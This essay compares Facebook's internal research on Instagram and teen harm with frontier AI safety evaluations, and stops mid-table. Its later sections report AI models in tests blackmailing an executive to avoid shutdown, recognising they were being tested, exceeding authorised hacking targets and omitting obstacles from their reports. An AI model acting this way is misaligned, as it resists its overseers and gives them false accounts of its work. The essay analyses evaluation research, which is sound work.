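# How Facebook's research on social media harm differs from frontier AI safety evaluations

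## Why are AI safety tests compared with Facebook's internal research?

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of the company's internal documents and gave them to US regulators, members of Congress and journalists. Some were unpublished studies by Facebook's own researchers of harm to users, including teenagers on Instagram, the company's photo-sharing app. Facebook executives had been giving Congress a more positive account. Reporters named the documents the Facebook Papers. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, while the stories were still coming out.

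Like Facebook, companies that build advanced AI test their own products for danger and see the results first. Critics of these companies often cite Facebook as a warning because they worry that a developer will learn from its tests that a model is dangerous, then keep quiet or reassure the public. Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that an AI company under a voluntary regime "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". They are not neutral observers, since their work includes helping AI whistleblowers.

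### What Haugen took, and what Facebook had been saying

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019, worked on civic misinformation and later on counter-espionage, and left in May 2021. *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare* (Morris, 2021) reports that she gave thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of pages to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates what listed companies tell investors. Some also went to the attorneys general of California, Vermont, Tennessee, Massachusetts and Nebraska. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories from the documents in mid-September. In October two groups of news organisations, one American and one European, followed with redacted copies that left out the names of users and junior employees.

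Bauder and Liedtke (2021) reported in *Whistleblower says Facebook routinely chose 'profit over safety'* that Haugen filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. She alleged that Facebook had broken the law by withholding information about the risks of its network. Because that charge concerns disclosure, it could stand even if the network were less harmful than Haugen believed.

Facebook had spoken publicly on this subject a few months before. In March 2021 a House committee asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, about teenagers' mental health. He testified that, in the research the company had seen, using social apps to connect with other people "can have positive mental health benefits". On 4 August Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked him to release the company's internal research on young users. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2021) announced the request in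 *Blackburn, Blumenthal Call on Facebook to Disclose Internal Research*. The senators also asked whether that research had ever found that Facebook's products could harm the mental health or well-being of children and teenagers. Facebook replied on 17 August that it knew of no agreement among researchers on how much screen time is too much. Six senators later compared these statements with the leaked findings in a letter to Zuckerberg, which Senator Dick Durbin's office (2023) published in *Durbin, Blumenthal, Bipartisan Group of Senators Demand Documents from Mark Zuckerberg*.

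Neither statement is plainly false. An app can help some people and harm others, and experts may well have disagreed about screen time. But the senators had asked what Facebook's research had found, and the company had material for an answer in its own files, including research in which teenagers described having little or no control over how Instagram made them feel. In a letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (2021) called the August answers "clearly evasive and misleading". "Evasive" seems to describe the reply about screen time better than "misleading" does. Similar cases at AI companies will probably involve true statements that leave things out, and only rarely outright lies.

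Facebook disputed nearly all of this. It accused the Journal of picking out the most damaging material, and responded to Haugen's testimony by writing that her account "just doesn't reflect the company we know". Fortune (2021) reported that Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, denied that the company had put engagement ahead of safety.

### What AI developers test

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. These companies run safety tests called evaluations, most of which address one of two questions.

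A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon, while a propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In a well-known example from 2025, an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios. Fortune (2025) criticized the headlines about an evil AI for frightening people over a test meant to find problems so that they could be addressed.

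Developers report many of these results in a system card, a document published with a model that covers its safety tests and safeguards. For example, Koch points out that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it acknowledged in the accompanying paper that the model is harder to monitor.

AI developers sometimes use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's AI model, to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".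 According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two outside researchers who have written with senior staff at both companies, said that developers had often not put safeguards on the models they use internally. Facebook had no close equivalent, since its researchers mostly studied products that millions of people already had on their phones.

### Who draws the comparison

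Casey Newton made the comparison in June 2024 in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a column in his technology newsletter, Platformer. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind had just posted an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about risk. Newton recognised a cycle in which a company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and at first gives their work priority. Then executives lose interest, commercial pressure takes over and the team loses its funding. Some of its members go public, and the company dissolves the team and announces that safety is now everyone's job. Newton wrote that this process had produced the whistleblower Frances Haugen at Meta and had reached the AI industry in 2024.

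Newton's comparison is about how companies treat dissenting staff, not about the content of any study. He warned readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations that they would probably be disappointed. Haugen had brought documents, while the letter's signatories gave a general warning and explained that their contracts forbade them to say more.

Antonina Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025) that an AI company's failures will become public one way or another, so the company can only choose between disclosing them itself and waiting for a leak. Her example is a leaked Meta policy that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. That leak is more recent than Haugen's, and she doesn't mention Haugen. She also praises Anthropic for its model cards and its work with outside evaluators,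 so she isn't claiming that every AI company behaves as the platforms did. Her premise that failures always come out is harder to accept, because nobody can count the failures that stayed secret, and Facebook's research came out because one employee decided to copy it.

Other writers draw different lessons from Facebook. Zoë Hitzig, who had quit OpenAI, wrote a New York Times essay in February 2026 that DT Next reprinted. She recalled that Facebook had once promised its users control over their data and votes on policy, then dropped both promises under pressure from its advertising business. She feared that advertising would weaken OpenAI's principles in the same way. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, draws the lesson that judges and juries will see a company's records of internal warnings and tests. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance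 Under New Pressure* describes a "Haugen effect", a growing concern since 2021 that companies will cut back sensitive research, or restrict access to the data, when the findings could hurt them. It raises the same concern about AI developers.

In this debate, "Facebook" can refer to at least four different problems: mistreated staff, broken promises, legal exposure and hidden research. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. For example, the breakup of a safety team doesn't show that the company hid research, since either can happen without the other.

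### The five claims in the Facebook precedent

The story about hidden research is the one that bears on safety tests. It consists of five claims:

1. Facebook had evidence that its products harmed people.
2. It kept that evidence inside the company.
3. Its public statements gave a different picture.
4. Outsiders could not find out for themselves.
5. It had commercial reasons for silence.

Haugen makes all five in the written testimony she gave the Senate in October 2021. On evidence, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) asserts that Facebook's own research had repeatedly confirmed the harms she was describing. Nick Clegg, then the company's vice president of policy and public affairs, objected that the evidence did not show social media to be the primary cause of political polarization. He may have been right, but a company can have serious evidence that it is hurting some of its users without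 being the main cause of anything.

Facebook kept its research internal and also contradicted it by making reassuring statements under questioning. A company that kept its evidence internal but said nothing about the risk would not have contradicted it. Facebook's secrecy is also harder to excuse as an oversight because two senators had asked for the research by letter on 4 August, and the public still didn't see it until it was leaked.

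Haugen mainly argues that outsiders could not check Facebook's claims. She compares Facebook with the tobacco industry, whose claims could be tested. When cigarette companies said that filters made smoking safer, independent scientists could test filtered cigarettes and disprove it. Nobody outside Facebook could do the same, because only the company knew how it chose what each user saw. In her words, "only Facebook gets to look under the hood". She likened its regulators to a transport department that may watch cars on the highway but may not ride in one or crash-test it. She thought even the Oversight Board, the panel Facebook had set up to review its decisions, was as blind as the public. If she is right, secrecy did far more damage at Facebook than it would have done in an industry whose products anyone can buy and test.

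Facebook earned most of its money from advertising, so it gained when people stayed longer. Haugen said that a 2018 change to the news feed had made the network more divisive. Bauder and Liedtke recount that Facebook found the new algorithms kept people coming back, which helped it sell more advertisements. Annual revenue rose from $56 billion in 2018 to a projected $119 billion in 2021. This explains why a company would keep a harmful feature, but not quite why it would hide research about it. The better evidence for that motive is that disclosure of the findings led Facebook to postpone indefinitely its planned version of Instagram for children. Haugen blamed the incentives and said that "no one at Facebook is malevolent."

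### When a difference matters

In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) compares AI models and social networks feature by feature and finds many differences. A chatbot is itself the user's conversation partner, while a social network connects people with one another. A chatbot usually gives one answer and stops, but a feed continues for as long as the user scrolls. Social media companies make most of their money from advertising, whereas the leading AI companies had so far relied more on subscriptions. Appel concludes that for regulation these are mostly differences of degree rather than kind, and that an analogy is by definition never a perfect match.

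Appel writes about regulating content, though, and a feature that matters for that may be irrelevant to whether a company hides its research. A difference weakens the Facebook analogy only if it undermines one of the five claims. Endless scrolling undermines none of them, since a company can hide a study about a product of any design. How a company earns money does matter, because it could change what the company gains by staying silent. It also matters that Facebook's researchers studied people while AI evaluators mostly study a model, because a model's test result may not be evidence of harm.

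Vykhrest points out that frontier AI systems generate content, make decisions and act, whereas social networks mainly amplified what their users wrote, and that the possible harms from AI extend to cyberattacks and weapons. If she is right, concealment by an AI developer would be worse than Facebook's, but the higher stakes are not evidence for or against any concealment.

OpenAI and Facebook both grew quickly under famous founders, and both lost safety staff who then criticised them publicly. These similarities aren't relevant to the comparison, because they don't show that OpenAI holds an unpublished finding.

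If one claim in the comparison with Facebook is false, that does not clear the company, either. A developer that published strong evidence of danger and released the model anyway would not be repeating Facebook's concealment, but people would have other reasons to object. A developer might also have no evidence of harm because it chose not to look. The claim that it had evidence would then be false, but the public would be no safer. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025), which draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals, includes influencing what research a company conducts, and how, among the practices that can obstruct risk management.

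## What did Facebook's researchers measure, and how strong was the evidence?

In 2019 and 2020 Facebook's researchers ran focus groups, diary studies and online surveys about Instagram and teenagers' mental health. In 2021, as The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported, they surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers to company records of how long each person had spent on Instagram and what they had seen there. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper by researchers at Harvard University, lists 19 studies of teenagers, with their methods, from the documents behind Haugen's complaints to the SEC. That count is slightly high because it includes a literature review and a note on software that guesses which users are teenagers.

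At various times, Facebook surveyed users, matched their answers to usage records, and ran randomized experiments. These methods support different conclusions, though people arguing about the documents have often treated the studies as a single body of proof. Asking teenagers whether Instagram makes them feel worse shows what they believe about Instagram. Matching their answers to usage records can show that people who see more of something also feel worse, but unhappy people may be seeking it out. To learn whether the app is the cause, researchers have to change something for a random group of users and compare them with everyone else.

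### What teenagers said about Instagram

Most of the public argument has been about two slide decks from late 2019. Facebook gave both to Congress on 29 September 2021 and published them the same day, with a note beside each slide on how to read it.

For the deck called "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", researchers held focus groups with 40 teenagers in the US and Britain and surveyed about 2,600 others. They chose the 40 for having reported trouble with body image, self-esteem, low mood or similar problems. One of the most quoted slides, "Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression", came from the focus groups. The slide described this reaction as unprompted, but Facebook's notes on it quote a discussion guide that had interviewers ask how social media might make someone's mental health worse, so the teenagers had some prompting at some stage. In *What Our Research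 Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), objected that the same teenagers had called Instagram's overall effect on them positive. Outside academics Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022) also found clear limitations in the deck in *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health*.

The Journal also reported a more alarming result from the survey in the same deck. Among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of the British users and 6% of the Americans traced them to Instagram. According to Facebook, the researchers had excluded teenagers who reported no problems or whose problems had all started elsewhere. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 16 reported suicidal thoughts that they felt began on Instagram. Facebook calls that about 1%, but it is closer to 0.6% on the sample sizes Raychoudhury gives. Sixteen people are far too few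 for an estimate about all teenagers, but their cases are still serious, and Facebook itself wrote that even one would be too many.

The "one in three" figure comes from the other deck, "Hard Life Moments". Researchers surveyed 22,410 Instagram users in six countries, aged from 13 to over 65. They asked each person six yes-or-no questions from a longer list about whether they had had trouble with sleep, loneliness, body image and so on in the past 30 days. These questions were about life in general and did not mention Instagram. Anyone who answered yes to at least one was then asked more about one such problem, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. This left few people answering about any one problem. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* puts the number of teenage girls who answered about body image at fewer than 150.

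Of the roughly 150 teen girls who had said they had body image problems, 22% said Instagram made them feel better about those problems and 45.5% said it made no difference, which leaves 32.5% who said it made them feel worse. The slide's headline, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", is therefore based on the answers of fewer than 50 girls and leaves out girls without body image problems. If, hypothetically, half of all girls on Instagram had such problems, the share of all girls who felt worse would be about one in six. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points, and this sample wasn't random.

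Facebook was right about the denominator of the "one in three" figure, but it was less fair in blaming the Journal, whose article did mention that the slide summarised research on girls who experience the issues. Facebook's own researchers wrote the misleading headline. A Meta data analyst has since told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal because outsiders will misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The "one in three" figure is a good example of such misinterpretation, but a reader inside Facebook could have made the same mistake.

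Facebook's defence was also flawed, because a survey of people's impressions is no better at proving help than at proving harm. Raychoudhury pointed out that on 11 of 12 problems, more girls said Instagram had helped than said it had hurt, and concluded that it "helps many teens who are struggling". Among girls who had felt lonely, 51% said Instagram made things better and 13% said worse. But Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of global safety, told senators on 30 September 2021 that "It's not causal research", according to Science News Explores' *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?* She was right, and this limitation weakens Facebook's reassuring numbers as much as the Journal's frightening ones.

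The complaint about tiny samples does not apply to the surveys that followed. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* lists one from April 2020 with 36,000 teenagers in the US, Britain and India. In it, 37% of girls said other people's Instagram posts made them feel worse about their looks "often" or "very often". The researchers then asked 50,590 people in ten countries a similar question and again got 37% for teenage girls. These percentages appear to cover girls in general, not just those with an existing problem. They are still self-reports, but a headline based on them would have been much better supported than the one that became famous.

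### Survey answers matched to usage records

Facebook could check what a person had seen, which outside academics usually can't. In 2018 it surveyed 20,000 American users about what it called problematic use and compared their answers with a month of their behavioural records. About 3% reported serious problems with sleep, work or relationships that they blamed on Facebook and found hard to change. Among teenagers and young adults, the figure was 4% to 6%.

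A larger study in the spring of 2020 surveyed about 100,000 Instagram users in nine countries. The researchers matched each person's answers with records of the like counts and celebrities they had seen, the filters they had used and the time they had spent in each part of the app. After adjusting for demographics, they found that people felt worse when comparing themselves with others if they had seen fashion posts, selfies, polished pictures of celebrities or posts with many likes. Posts about gratitude and community were associated with feeling better. About 15,000 people took the survey a second time, so the researchers could also track changes in individuals.

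This is more informative than asking a teenager to guess what Instagram does to her, but it doesn't establish cause. A girl may follow fashion accounts because she already worries about her looks, and the records would look the same if the accounts had caused the worry.

### Hiding the likes

Facebook ran experiments to find out whether product changes would cost it money, and at least once it used an experiment to measure users' feelings. In November 2019, it began a six-week test, called Project Daisy, that hid the like counts on other people's posts from some Instagram users. Researchers surveyed these users and a comparison group before the test, in its third week and just after it ended. People with hidden counts cared less about likes and were less likely to compare their own totals with other people's. A later analysis found that hiding likes reduced negative social comparison by 2%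 overall. Instagram's revenue fell by about 1%, with a margin of error almost as large.

Instagram finally released the feature in May 2021 as an opt-in setting. The Harvard researchers suspect commercial motives, though Facebook's own team had found the case for launching so finely balanced that it called the decision "a judgment call". The Facebook Papers did contain causal evidence about how a design choice affects people's feelings, but it concerned a single feature and the effect was small.

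### Project Mercury

A test of like counts can't show what the whole app does to people. For that, researchers run deactivation studies, which compare users who stop using a platform with users who continue. In 2020 Facebook ran one with the survey firm Nielsen, called Project Mercury. The results became widely known in November 2025, through a court filing by lawyers for American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies.

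Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that, according to internal documents in a court filing, people who gave up Facebook for a week afterwards reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that the company then called off further work and attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about Facebook. Firstpost adds that the project, called Mercury, had more stages planned. Some employees were unhappy with the decision, including a researcher who wrote that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison", followed by an unhappy face. Another worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies knowing cigarettes were bad and not telling anyone.

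Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to Fast Company, he said the researchers had failed to overcome "expectation effects", in which people's beliefs shape what they perceive. In his view, the finding "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform."

Stone's objection is reasonable. In a good drug trial, half the patients take a placebo without knowing it, but people who give up Facebook know they have done so. Someone who had spent years reading that Facebook was bad for people might well report feeling better after a week away because they expected to. The objection shows that the result is uncertain. It also applies to some degree to every deactivation study, including a much larger one that Facebook was running with academics the same year. If Facebook doubted the result, it could have designed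 a better test, and the plaintiffs complain that it stopped instead.

Outsiders had little evidence to judge by when the story broke. The underlying documents weren't public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them, although Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. The passages quoted in the press show whether people felt better or worse, but not by how much. Lawyers suing the company also chose those passages.

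Mercury changes how Davis's answer to the senators looks. She was right that the Instagram surveys weren't causal research, but by then the company had also run a study that one of its own researchers considered causal, and had not published it. The school districts also allege that Meta misled Congress when it claimed to have no ability to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury is weaker evidence for that allegation, because we can learn little about girls on Instagram from a study of people leaving Facebook.

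### A larger experiment with outside academics

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues published the other 2020 deactivation study in 2025 as *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They describe it as the largest ever experiment on how quitting social media affects people's emotions. Facebook recruited participants through invitations at the top of users' feeds in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. The main analysis covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week.

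The researchers picked 27% of them at random and offered each $150 to stay away for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay away for only the first week. Before and after, everyone reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Because the researchers also paid the comparison group to take a short break, everyone believed they were in a study about quitting. This reduces the problem of expectations that Stone raised but doesn't remove it, because people who stayed away for six weeks knew they had done so.

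People who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the comparison group on an index of the three feelings. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and these effects are small. Allcott and colleagues calculate that leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and leaving Instagram would move them slightly less. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to about four people in every hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of that effect.

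The Facebook result is very unlikely to be a fluke. The Instagram result is less certain because, although it looked significant on its own, it missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance after they corrected for testing 61 outcomes.

Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, nearly three times the average for that platform. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and anyone who divides a sample into enough groups will find one with a large effect by chance, so the finding needs repeating. It does fit what teenage girls had told Facebook in its surveys.

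Quitting could matter more or less than these averages suggest. Fewer than 1% of the people Facebook invited finished the study. Those who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps, so the experiment compares Instagram with apps like TikTok and YouTube. It doesn't show what would happen if a teenager went outside instead. Participants also quit while their friends stayed, and a girl might feel quite different if all her classmates quit with her.

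Allcott and colleagues also tried the usual non-experimental methods on their own data, comparing heavy users with light users and following the same people over time. The estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and sometimes even had the wrong sign. This is a serious reason for caution about Facebook's matched surveys, which may have exaggerated the harm or missed some of it.

Several of the study's authors worked at Meta. The academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta had agreed that it could not block any results. Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the wider project, called this "independence by permission from Meta" in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The findings on emotions came out as a working paper in April 2025, more than four years after the last survey answers.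 Still, two experiments from the same year had pointed the same way, and Meta published the one it had agreed not to block.

### Bad experiences in the past week

In the summer of 2021, the company also asked a random sample of Instagram users about specific things that had happened to them there. The survey is now associated with Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who testified against the company in August 2026, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*.

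The researchers wrote questions about 22 kinds of bad experience and asked each person five of them, picked at random. The results appear in slides by Instagram (2024) that became public as a court exhibit. In the previous seven days, 51.6% of respondents had had at least one of the five experiences they were asked about. This figure counts minor problems, such as seeing too many ads or having the app crash, as well as serious ones, such as unwanted sexual advances. Because nobody answered all 22 questions, the share who had at least one of the 22 experiences must have been higher.

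The figures for single questions are more useful. Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. In the same age group, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls had been targets of bullying. When people received unwanted sexual advances, the sender was a stranger 93.8% of the time. The breakdown by age leaves out about a third of respondents, who quit before the last question, which asked their age.

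These are also self-reports, but more reliable ones. A teenager probably knows whether a stranger propositioned her on Instagram a few days ago, though she may be wrong about whether Instagram has made her anxious. If the message itself is the harm, researchers don't need an experiment to establish that it happened on Instagram. They would still need to establish how far Instagram's design was responsible.

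The survey also included an experiment. For half a year, Instagram had withheld its latest well-being changes from some users, known as a holdout group, and the researchers compared them with everyone else to see whether the changes had worked. Users who had the changes reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting, but more worry about how Instagram used their data. The researchers reported no other statistically significant differences, even though they had chosen a sample large enough to detect a change of one percentage point.

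### Accounts for people who did not exist

Facebook also tested its own system without surveying users. In 2019 one of its researchers opened an account for an invented user, Carol Smith, a conservative mother from North Carolina who followed Fox News and Donald Trump. Within two days Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory that Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers. The account didn't join them, but within a week its feed was full of groups and pages that had broken Facebook's rules, including those on hate speech and disinformation. After NBC News described the researcher's report, "Carol's Journey to QAnon", in October 2021, Facebook replied that this was a study of one hypothetical user and that it had helped inform the decision to remove QAnon from the platform.

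Earlier in 2019, another researcher had opened an account as a user in Kerala, India, and followed every recommendation for three weeks. The New York Times reported that hate speech, misinformation and celebrations of violence flooded the feed. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* lists a short internal update on eating disorders but doesn't describe its method. The update concluded that users who look for eating disorder content will get more of it over time.

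In a test like this, the researcher controls everything the account does, so Facebook's system is responsible for the recommendations that follow. The test is therefore strong evidence about the recommendation system, at least for that account in that week. It provides no evidence about how the recommendations would affect a real person's beliefs or family, because Carol was invented. These tests are the closest thing in the Facebook Papers to what AI developers do when they place a model in an invented situation and watch how it behaves.

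### Self-reports, correlations and causes

| Research | Kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two Instagram decks, 2019 | Self-reports, from small or selected groups | Some troubled teenagers blamed Instagram |
| Larger teen surveys, 2020–21 | Self-reports | Over a third of girls often felt worse about their looks because of posts |
| Surveys matched to usage records | Correlations | People who saw certain posts compared themselves more unhappily |
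| Project Daisy | Causal | Hiding likes slightly reduced social comparison |
| Project Mercury | Causal according to staff; Meta disputes the method | A week off Facebook improved reported mood, by an undisclosed amount |
| Allcott and colleagues | Causal | Leaving Facebook slightly improved adults' mood; Instagram less certain |
| Bad-experience survey | Self-reports of events, plus a causal test of safety changes | Harassment was common; half a year of changes did little |
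| Test accounts | Direct tests of recommendations | Facebook could steer a new account towards extreme material |

Facebook therefore did have evidence of harm, although it was patchier than the headlines suggested. The evidence was strongest for harassment and other unwanted contact, where users were reporting things that had happened to them. On mood, thousands of girls had told the company that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies, and there was separate experimental evidence that people feel slightly better after leaving Facebook. A careful company would have taken this combined evidence seriously, even though it couldn't show how many girls Instagram had harmed.

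Facebook lacked a good experiment on teenagers. Allcott and colleagues enrolled only adults, and Mercury concerned the Facebook platform, where teenagers made up about 5% of users. An experiment on minors would have raised questions about consent and payment. But Facebook knew how to begin one, because it had already hidden like counts from teenagers on Instagram and surveyed them about how they felt.

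## What do AI safety evaluations measure, and what can they say about harm?

An AI safety test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous or that it misbehaves under certain conditions. But developers often run these tests before any customers have used the model, so it usually hasn't hurt anyone yet and may never do so.

### Sixteen hours with Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work have to apply for it. Before the release, Anthropic had to judge how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

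Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5, CB-1 concerns making weapons of known kinds and CB-2 concerns making new kinds. Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours to work on a hard research problem with the model's help. One problem was about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another was about rare earths. Presumably Anthropic chose these subjects so that the scientists could use relevant skills without designing a weapon. Graders then scored the teams' reports, partly on whether the plans were feasible.

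Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's results. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, said they could not have finished in time without it. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited only loosely relevant papers and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

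Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision. He also doubted that this method would reveal a truly dangerous model in advance. His first complaint seems right to me, because without a stated cut-off, outsiders can't reconstruct how Anthropic used the scores to reach its judgement.

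Like Facebook's surveys, the estimates of time saved rely on guesses rather than a comparison group. The scientists and graders guessed what would have happened without the model, much as teenagers guessed how they would have felt without Instagram. Experts are probably better at this kind of guess, but a comparison with teams that did the same work without the model would be more reliable.

Mowshowitz objected more strongly to the decision that the same model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. METR (2026), which tests AI models, had found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In a separate report, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic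 had cited the lack of a sustained twofold speed-up as a reason for not raising its assessment. METR's estimate is so close to two, and so uncertain, that it could support a decision either way.

Some capability evaluations are closer to real misuse than others. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Someone who wanted to do damage would still need a real laboratory and a dangerous organism.

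Tests of hacking can use real software. In OpenAI's testing, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of the problems might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Predicting a real attack from this result takes much less guesswork than predicting an epidemic from a test in a simulated laboratory.

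A high capability rating doesn't necessarily stop a release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and launched both. The rating describes what the models could do, but harm depends partly on who can access those abilities.

### A decoy within reach

After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a propensity evaluation. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) includes a test of this kind, with hard hacking problems and a honeypot, a decoy target that the model should leave alone.

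The score is the share of attempts in which the model went beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI offered this result as evidence that customers could delegate tasks to the new model with more confidence, and began releasing the model the same day.

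A drop from 48% to zero is large, and the test is usefully based on a failure that had already happened. However, a developer that knows about a failure will try to train it away, and a model can learn to pass one test without becoming more careful in general. OpenAI evidently saw the need to address this, because six days after publishing the system card it clarified which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot test related to training.

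OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than the previous model to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the name "blocker deception". In response, OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding tool, that substantially reduced the omissions.

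### The blackmail scenario

The best-known propensity evaluation is the blackmail scenario in Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. A model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The researchers didn't tell the model to blackmail him, but they deliberately left it few other ways to prevent the shutdown. They counted how often it threatened to reveal the affair.

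Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the planned shutdown and the conflict between the company's plans and the model's goals, the models almost never blackmailed anyone.

This is better evidence of cause than most of Facebook's. The researchers changed the situation, ran it again and saw the behaviour nearly disappear, so they knew what had caused it. Nobody can repeat a teenager's year without Instagram to make the same comparison. But the 96% is a rate for one contrived story, and is almost no help in estimating how often a model would blackmail a customer. The researchers knew of no such case in real use.

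Newer models' scores on this scenario are harder to interpret. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, on a suite of scenarios in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, Anthropic declined to publish the full results. The model's output had often included remarks that the situation looked like a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's had, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency. Even a score of zero would be weak evidence of how the model would really behave if it had identified the executive as fictional.

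### From a test result to an injury

Several things have to happen before dangerous behavior seen in a test hurts anyone. The model has to behave the same way outside the test. Someone has to create the conditions for it, for instance by asking for help with a weapon or by giving the model access to a system it could damage. The safeguards around the model have to fail. Even then, the result may not hurt anyone, for example if the model produces an unworkable plan for a weapon.

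Facebook's surveys had already passed most of these steps, because they covered real people using the live product with whatever protections it had.

| Step | Biology test of Mythos 5.2 | Scope test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Instagram's bad-experience survey |
|---|---|---|---|
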